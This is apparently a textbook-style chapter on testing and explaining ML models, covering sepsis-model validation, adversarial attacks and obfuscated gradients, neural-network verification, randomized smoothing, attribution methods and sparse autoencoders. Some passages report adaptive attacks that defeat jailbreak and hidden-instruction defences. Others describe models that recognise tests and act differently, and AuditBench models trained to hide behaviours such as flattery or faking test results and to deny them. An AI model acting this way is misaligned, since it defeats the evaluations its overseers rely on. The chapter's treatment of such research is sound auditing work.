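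Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a combination of many decision trees that each hospital trains on its own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with thresholds set to give a sensitivity of 60% at each site.

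| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four sites | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but the four health systems needed very different thresholds. For 60% sensitivity, the threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The screening clinics run the same risk with their fixed threshold.

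The 60% sensitivity in Michigan also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Counting the excluded cases as missed would lower the sensitivity to 42%. This may be too harsh, because the study's definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, so doctors probably recognised many of these cases themselves.

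Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. An external test shows how a model performed at one site over one period. Results from four sites ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so a fifth hospital would still face considerable uncertainty about how the model would perform there. A product can also remain in use after bad results. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

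### Field trials and injected faults

The empirical methods are field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking. In a field trial, the developers run the complete system where people will use it. They can start in silent mode, in which the software records its scores without showing them to the nurse, and every patient gets a laboratory test. The sepsis researchers similarly let the first version run in the background while the second triggered alerts. A field trial can reveal problems that no image collection contains, such as a radiographer routinely cropping the top of the lungs, but it covers only the clinics and season in which it took place.

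In a posteriori testing, experts judge a system's outputs after it has produced them. This suits tasks without a single correct answer, such as summarising a patient's record. Experts often disagree, so at least two should judge each output independently, without knowing which version of the system produced it.

Engineers can also cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. For example, they can change single bits in the computer's memory while the model runs. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a parameter with the value 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which can ruin every later calculation.

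Faults in the software around the model are at least as important. The testers might cut the network connection halfway through an image transfer, send two patients' files in the wrong order, or fill the disk. The worst outcome is a result that looks normal. If the software fills the missing half of an X-ray with black, the model may return a low score because the black area contains no lesions, and the patient goes home. The test should check that the software reports an error, not just that it keeps running. Passing shows that the system can handle the faults the testers tried, but they may not know everything that can break.

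### Attacks that were too weak

Attack tests search for the worst input instead of drawing a random sample. The ISO/IEC draft covers them in only a short paragraph. Testers set a limit on the size of the perturbation and measure how often attacks within that limit cause a wrong answer. The draft's suggested attacks include the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in one step, and projected gradient descent, which searches in many small steps and is also used in adversarial training.

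Both depend on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the model robust. For example, if the software rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. Such a change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack fails because it has no direction to follow. Yet a change from 0.54 to 0.56 still turns 0.5 into 0.6, so images that fool the model still exist.

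In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Against defences that used rounding, they skipped the rounding step when calculating the direction of the attack but kept it when checking the result. Against defences that change the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on misleading gradients.

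Researchers now expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which testers design with full knowledge of the defence. These attacks are hard to design well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences, although many of the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

Testers also check the attack itself. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed. Attacks should also work better with many small steps than with one large step, and better with full knowledge of the model than with none. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty and the measured robustness too high.

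Standardised attack suites provide a minimum test of robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses. Three of the attacks follow gradients, while the fourth makes random changes to the input and uses only the model's scores, so misleading gradients do not stop it. AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers reported for all but one of more than 50 published models, often by more than ten percentage points. A developer who follows the ISO/IEC draft and runs only a basic gradient attack could therefore repeat the mistakes of 2018. The final standard should at least require the checks above and an attack that does not use gradients.

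The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### Proving a property with intervals

Even if a strong attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Formal verification can settle the question for a defined set of inputs. According to ISO/IEC, the software that does this, called a verifier, has three possible results: a proof that the property holds, a counterexample that violates it, or no conclusion.

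The basic technique replaces each input with an interval and calculates which outputs are possible. Take a neuron with two inputs, *a* and *b*, that computes

ReLU(2*a* − *b* + 0.5)

In this example, a neuron computes 2*a* − *b* + 0.5 and then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest *a* and highest *b* give the smallest result, 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. The highest *a* and lowest *b* give the largest, 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the output lies in [1.0, 1.6] for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs. The verifier passes this interval to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the final score.

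The intervals soon become too wide. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2*a* − *b*), whose output lies in [0.5, 1.1], and the next layer subtracts this output from the first neuron's. Interval arithmetic gives a range from 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1 to 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. But the two outputs always differ by exactly 0.5, because 2*a* − *b* cancels out. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the result stays positive, although it always does.

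Better verifiers express the limits on each neuron's value as linear formulas of the inputs, so that shared terms can cancel. This works less well for a neuron whose value before the ReLU could be either positive or negative, because no single linear formula describes both cases. If the limits are too wide for a proof, the verifier splits the problem into the two cases and calculates new limits for each. Thirty such neurons can lead to about a billion combinations. Verifiers can usually rule out most of them early, but they often run out of time because in the worst cases too many remain.

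### What verifiers can now prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six of the 24 problem groups.

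| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

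For most image classifiers, the property to prove was that no input change within a set size limit alters the predicted class. For other problems, it was that an output always rises with a certain input, or that a controller keeps a drone stable. The aircraft networks have only five inputs. Their problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished, but three verifiers now solve all 186 within a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

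A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. It failed to solve more than a third of the vision transformer problems, even though the designers had simplified these networks to make verification easier. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Two of the three traffic sign networks recognised more than 95% of German signs, yet the verifier found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems and proved none.

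Networks that developers train to be easy to verify are also less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the better of two such networks classified 57.2% of clean images correctly and was proven robust on 35.5%. The RobustBench leader classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly and 73.7% under attack, but its robustness is not proven. Testing with attacks can overestimate robustness because attacks can miss damaging inputs, while a verifier can underestimate it by running out of time. For the network proven robust on 35.5% of images, only 1.3% of images were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so the uncertainty is small.

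A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the winner. But the organisers of that benchmark had removed images with known counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Verifiers also usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, so a proof that holds only by a tiny margin may fail on the actual machine. Developers who rely on a proof should confirm it with a second, independent verifier. New verifiers are becoming easier to build. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second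 with no wrong answers.

An X-ray with a million pixels has about seven times as many inputs as VGG-16, but the developers do not have to let every pixel vary independently. The contrast formula from their training software has one variable, *c*. If they add the formula to the front of the network as an extra layer, the verifier can check whether a patient's score stays above the threshold for every *c* between 0.6 and 1. The competition includes similar problems, in which a few numbers control how an image changes. A proof would cover all the contrast levels between the four that the developers tested, but only for one patient's image. They would have to repeat it for several hundred patients and treat the share of successful proofs as a statistical result.

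### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for networks that are too large for a verifier, because it uses only the network's outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the class that the network chooses most often. A small change to the original image only slightly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

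Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and *p* a lower limit on the probability that the model chooses the leading class. If *p* is above one half, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

radius = *σ* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is about 2.33, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

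The formula is proven, but *p* has to be estimated from a sample. Showing with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies if the model chooses the same class every time, and more if it does not. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier was correct and had a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the images.

On pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers turning any single pixel from black to white, but a change spread evenly over a million pixels can be only about 0.001 per pixel. A 20% loss of contrast is far larger. If pixels typically differ from the average brightness by 0.2, each changes by about 0.04, for a total distance of 40. The guarantee would therefore help an immigration authority that fears subtle tampering, but would not cover the portable machines in the clinics.

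Noise at *σ* = 0.5 can easily hide a faint lesion, so the smoothed model may miss more tuberculosis than the original. Halving the noise would preserve more detail but halve the radius for the same *p*. The guarantee covers only the prediction's stability, so the radius can be large even when the smoothed model wrongly clears a sick patient.

### Why language models have no comparable certificate

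Each of these guarantees requires a defined set of inputs and a property that a computer can check. For an image classifier, the set might be "every image within 8/255 of this one" and the property "the predicted class stays the same". Nobody can define the set of all requests that a language model might receive, or write a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The largest language models are also harder to verify because they have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16 and use the transformer design, which is difficult to verify even in small models.

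The sentence classifier in the table shows how much testers have to simplify. For each sentence, they generated variants with typing errors, different words or a new structure. A language model converted each variant into a point defined by 30 numbers, and the testers drew the smallest box containing these points. The verifier then checked whether a small classifier gave the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence. The check also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

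Agents are harder to test because they act in long sequences, and each action changes what the agent sees next. ISO/IEC recommend statistical tests of such sequences only if the range of possible outputs is small enough and the testers try a sufficient number of them. An agent that can write any email or run any command has too many possible outputs for this. Developers can still test it on many realistic tasks and pay people to attack it, but the results apply only to those tasks and attackers. Some recent models also recognise tests and act on that recognition, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 doing this in 43% of the model's audit transcripts.

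## Using explanations to find faults in a model

When a test shows that the X-ray model misses too many patients, engineers can use explanations to look for the cause. They usually guess what the model relies on, then look at explanations of a few cases that could confirm or refute the guess. Next, they change that feature in the input and check whether the output changes. After repairing the data or the model, they repeat the original tests.

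Suppose sensitivity is much higher at one of the three training hospitals than at the other two. The developers suspect that the model is using the text marker, a letter printed in the corner of that hospital's images. They make heat maps for images of both sick and healthy patients from that hospital, because neither group's scores should depend on the letter. If a heat map highlights the corner, they erase the marker and run the model again. The rerun is better evidence than the heat map because it directly tests how the model responds to the change, without relying on the assumptions used to calculate the heat map.

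Researchers call a model that depends on such a clue a "Clever Hans" predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was actually reading his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he couldn't see them.

### Dividing a score among features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Developers use them to divide a model's output among the features of an input. For example, an X-ray might have two features, a lung opacity (a pale patch that can be a sign of tuberculosis) and the hospital's text marker. The developers remove one or both features from the image and record the model's output each time.

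| Features in the image | Model output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Lung opacity only | 0.5 |
| Text marker only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The opacity raises the output by 0.3 if it comes first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and by 0.6 if the marker is already there (from 0.3 to 0.9), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The marker raises the output by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. The marker is a printed letter with no medical meaning, so its value of 0.25 shows that the model is using a shortcut.

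For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs through every set of features that does not contain *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in that set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each fraction is one half.

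Twenty features already have about a million combinations, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model. For an X-ray, developers can group the pixels into regions and treat each region as one feature. They also have to choose what replaces a region when it is treated as absent. Covering the opacity with a black square creates an image unlike any real X-ray, so the model's output may mean little. Healthy lung tissue from elsewhere in the image is a better replacement, but different replacements can give different Shapley values.

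Shapley values are also easy to misread. Suppose the threshold for a flag is 0.6. A developer might subtract the marker's 0.25 from 0.9, get 0.65 and conclude that the patient would be flagged without the marker. But the output without the marker is 0.5, so the patient would go home. The marker's Shapley value is lower than the true loss of 0.4 because the method assigns half of the features' joint effect to the opacity. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people often drew unsupported conclusions from feature-importance scores. Showing them a more suitable explanation did not reliably correct the mistake.

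### Gradients, relevance and counterfactuals

Calculating Shapley values requires many runs of the model, while a gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass. Attackers use the gradient to find which pixels to change, and engineers can highlight the same pixels in a heat map. But the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a pixel, which can differ from how much that pixel contributed to the output.

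For example, suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the density of an opacity goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At a density of 0.8 the gradient is zero, so the heat map ignores the opacity although it is the whole reason for the score. Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image *b* to the real image *x*:

attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) × (average gradient for pixel *i* on the path from *b* to *x*)

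In the example, the gradient is 2 on the first five-eighths of the path and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1.25. Multiplying this by the distance of 0.8 gives 1, the full score.

The attributions depend on the baseline image. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero because it does not differ from the baseline. This is a problem when detecting tuberculosis, which can leave air-filled cavities that look dark on an X-ray. Expected gradients avoid relying on a single baseline by averaging over many real images, such as X-rays of healthy patients.

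Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the model's output. It divides the output among the neurons in the last layer according to their contributions, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, and continues back to the pixels of the input image, whose shares add up to the output.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the result. This works well for a loan application with ten entries. For an image, the smallest such change usually produces an adversarial example, which is useless to a doctor. Developers therefore need to restrict the search to realistic images, for instance with a second network that has learned what X-rays look like.

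### Shortcuts that explanations revealed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. On horse pictures, relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector model it highlighted the lower left corner, where about one in five horse pictures had a source tag. The researchers then tested whether the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. Its horse score fell sharply when they cut the tag out, and it classified a photograph of a Ferrari as a horse when they added one. The neural network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag.

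Thousands of heat maps are too many to inspect by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that sorts them into groups with similar patterns. For horses, it found four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag on upright pictures, and a tag on wide ones. It also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, because this padding was usually plain blue sky. The developers of the X-ray system could apply the same method to their 60,000 training images and examine a few from each group, without having to suspect the marker first.

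The closest real case to the X-ray system comes from 2020, when several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from similar data. The images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 images with it came from scientific publications and websites, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The model lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

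Heat maps made with expected gradients sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added and removed markers.

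DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a healthy patient. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell to about 1/280 for the sick patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the sick patient's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the healthy patient's odds more. These figures come from a single pair of images, but they confirm that the markers affected the output.

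The poor results in Spain had already shown that the model was unfit for use there. The explanations revealed the likely cause. They also showed that the Spanish results were partly misleading, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both countries. A model can therefore pass an external test for the wrong reasons. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. As a remedy, they propose collecting better data and more clinically relevant labels, but they did not show that a model repaired using the explanations performs better.

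### Faults that heat maps miss

In these cases the shortcut was a visible object in a fixed place, and the researchers confirmed it by editing images. A heat map without such a check is less reliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend at all on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

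Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests because their heat maps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, produced almost the same map for a network with random parameters. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because the sign of the attributions changed, but the maps still showed the outline of a bird and looked convincing.

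*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, even a poor method will highlight it. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. Failing the original test is therefore not enough to reject a method for every task. The developers of the X-ray system can run the random-parameter test on their own images in an afternoon, and should distrust any method whose heat maps of the lungs stay the same after the parameters are randomized.

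In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder question of whether engineers can find a shortcut they do not already suspect. They planted three shortcuts in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they trained some models that relied on one of these shortcuts and others that did not.

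The heat maps highlighted the tag both in models that relied on it and in models that did not. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the score was 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. A highlighted text marker is therefore a reason to erase the marker and rerun the model, but it does not establish that the model relies on the marker. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

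In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Median rating of the model with a shortcut | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

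TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as "stripes". Participants rejected the faulty model only when they used TCAV and the researchers had already told them what to look for. The other ratings are less bleak than the paper's title suggests. Explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 even among people who had received no warning, but 3 is a neutral rating and would be unlikely to stop a release.

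*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare the methods. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using heat maps to confirm a specific suspicion. An engineer would take images that contain the suspected feature and produce heat maps for the output that the feature would favour. For the X-ray system, this means using images with the marker and explaining the tuberculosis score.

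Some shortcuts, such as one hospital's typical contrast, have no fixed place in the image, so finding them requires checking the data instead. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a classifier can tell sick patients from healthy ones, its property is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays compiled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends checking images before training, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily remove a shortcut.

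### How engineers use and misread explanations

In practice, explanations are used mainly for debugging. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. The most common users were machine learning engineers checking their own models, and the most common method was feature importance, usually Shapley values. In five of the eight uses the paper lists in detail, the explanations were for engineers. The others were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. No interviewee had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole rather than single outputs.

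Several organisations withheld explanations from the people affected because the explanations often disagreed with experts' understanding. Realistic counterfactuals were also hard to find, and many methods returned the nearest training example with the opposite result. Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group concerned with responsible AI, so the sample probably overstates how common this use was.

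Data scientists can miss faults even when an explanation shows them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers had planted common problems in the data. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed. One participant found a category that appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues but rated their confidence in understanding the explanatory charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense because the chart showed it clearly.

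In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, half saw charts manipulated to swap the most and least important features. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but about as willing to put it into use. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds considered the model ready. The survey carried no real consequences and participants could not explore the data themselves, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

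Later research mostly confirms these results. Kaur and colleagues (2024) list several more studies in which both practitioners and laypeople trusted such tools too much. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, still cites Bhatt's and Kaur's findings as the current state of knowledge.

Newer experiments suggest that explanations work less well when the model is wrong, which is when an engineer most needs them. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), participants in a debugging task answered correctly about 80% of the time on images the model had classified correctly, but only 69% of the time on images it had misclassified. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), laypeople were shown similar training examples as explanations,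 and rated their helpfulness at about 4.4 when the model was right and about 3.2 when it was wrong. An unconvincing explanation could still be a useful warning if people took it as a reason to doubt the output.

The developers of the X-ray system can guard against overconfidence by testing their reviewers on a model with a known fault. They could train a second model on images with an artificial marker, mix its heat maps with those of the real model, and see whether the reviewers notice that the second model relies on the marker. If the reviewers miss this, their approval of the real model is weak evidence that it has no similar fault.

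### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the use of post hoc explanations, which are added after training, for high-stakes decisions. According to Kaur and colleagues, she argues that these explanations may not faithfully represent the model's behaviour. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be as complicated as the model, so any simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and nobody knows which. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read directly instead.

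A points system is the simplest kind. A nurse might add two points for a cough of more than two weeks, two for weight loss and one for contact with a patient, and order a test at three points. Generalised additive models (GAMs) are more flexible:

score = constant + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Each function *f* depends on one feature and can have any shape, so an engineer can plot it and look for oddities such as a jump at age 38. Together, the plots show exactly what the model computes.

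In the census experiment, the GAM was right 90.7% of the time and the more complex model, a large set of decision trees, 90.4%. This result does not support the objection, often made by supporters of complex models, that simple ones are less accurate. Participants also read the GAM's charts more accurately than the Shapley charts and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were manipulated. For tabular data, the burden of proof should therefore lie with anyone who prefers the complex model.

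This reply is stronger for images. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so a GAM with a million plots, one for each pixel, would be unreadable in practice. A purely additive model also cannot represent features that strengthen each other's effects. In the Shapley example, adding the separate effects of the opacity and the marker to 0.2 gives 0.6, but the model's output is 0.9. That joint effect was a fault, but others are medically valid, such as a symptom that means more in an older patient.

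Others object that being able to read a model does not make people careful. Data scientists in both of Kaur's studies trusted the GAM too much as well. Kaur and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found it easier to predict what a model with few features would do, but were no more willing to follow its advice. Too much detail made them more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

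Concept bottleneck models are a partly readable option for images. One network estimates concepts that a radiologist would recognise, such as an opacity, a cavity or fluid around the lung, and a simple formula combines these into a score. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a way to repair such a model, in which a user marks the concepts that should not matter and the software removes them and retrains the model. Six computer science graduate students, or groups of them, tried the marking step on photographs rather than X-rays. The weak point is the first network, which remains as hard to read as any other. If it has learned to report a cavity whenever the hospital's marker appears in the image, the formula will look medically sound even though the score still depends on the marker.

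A sensible compromise for the screening clinics is to keep the image network but use a readable formula to combine its score with age, symptoms or other entries in a table. Less of the system then needs post hoc explanations.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254

An engineer choosing among these methods can start with ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, and it sets out separate objectives for developers, users, auditors, regulators and the people a system affects.

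The specification covers the life of an AI system from conception to retirement. It classifies explanations by the expertise they require, their scope, their depth and their form, which can be numbers, images, text or examples. It includes post hoc methods, inherently interpretable models and simpler techniques such as error analysis and ablation (removing a part and measuring the effect). It also treats the explanation tool as a component that needs its own evaluation, which is consistent with the finding that some heat maps barely depend on the model.

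In the ISO/IEC draft, the headings of the annex on limitations include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, which are close to the errors that Kaur and colleagues observed. The specification offers guidance and a non-exhaustive list of methods. Developers can cite it in the technical file to show that they chose their method for a reason, but an auditor still needs the result of the rerun without the marker to know whether the model is sound.

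### Tracing features inside a language model

A heat map over the words of a prompt reveals little about how a language model works through several steps. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer calculates for every word or word fragment. A single number is usually involved in many unrelated topics, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

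A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites these activations as a combination of features that are easier to interpret. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Training minimises:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*f*<sub>*i*</sub>|

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations *x̂*. The second penalises active features so that only a few are active at once, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then name each feature, for example "criticism of governments", after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess, which they can test by raising or lowering the feature and seeing how the model's answer changes. The features never rebuild the activations perfectly, so a fault can lie in the part the autoencoder leaves out.

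An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features contribute to its output for a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace parts of the network with sparse features, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word, and delete weak links until the graph is small enough to read. Suppose a language model reads a nurse's notes and recommends a tuberculosis test. The graph might show a path to that recommendation from "cough for three weeks" through a feature for chronic infection, or from the name of the patient's district. Because the graph describes the replacement network, an engineer has to switch off the district feature in the original model, or change the district in the notes, and check whether the recommendation changes.

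In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured whether such tools help find faults. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or faking the results of software tests, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if one was right.

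The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second language model wrote many varied text openings, the target model continued them, and the agent read the results. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall, although they helped with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified this bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it, but two tools that only sampled the model's text reached 15 of 16.

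Finding a relevant feature was often not enough to identify the fault. For the model that faked test results, the autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. Human investigators may do better. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams discovered that researchers had trained a model to exploit errors in its reward system. The effect of tools that read activations also depended on the model under investigation. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents about their behaviour, but lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. A more capable agent might use the same features better, but faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

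These results suggest that most engineers should test a model with varied prompts before examining its internal features. Like heat maps, internal features are more useful once engineers have a specific suspicion to check.

### Reasoning that models write out

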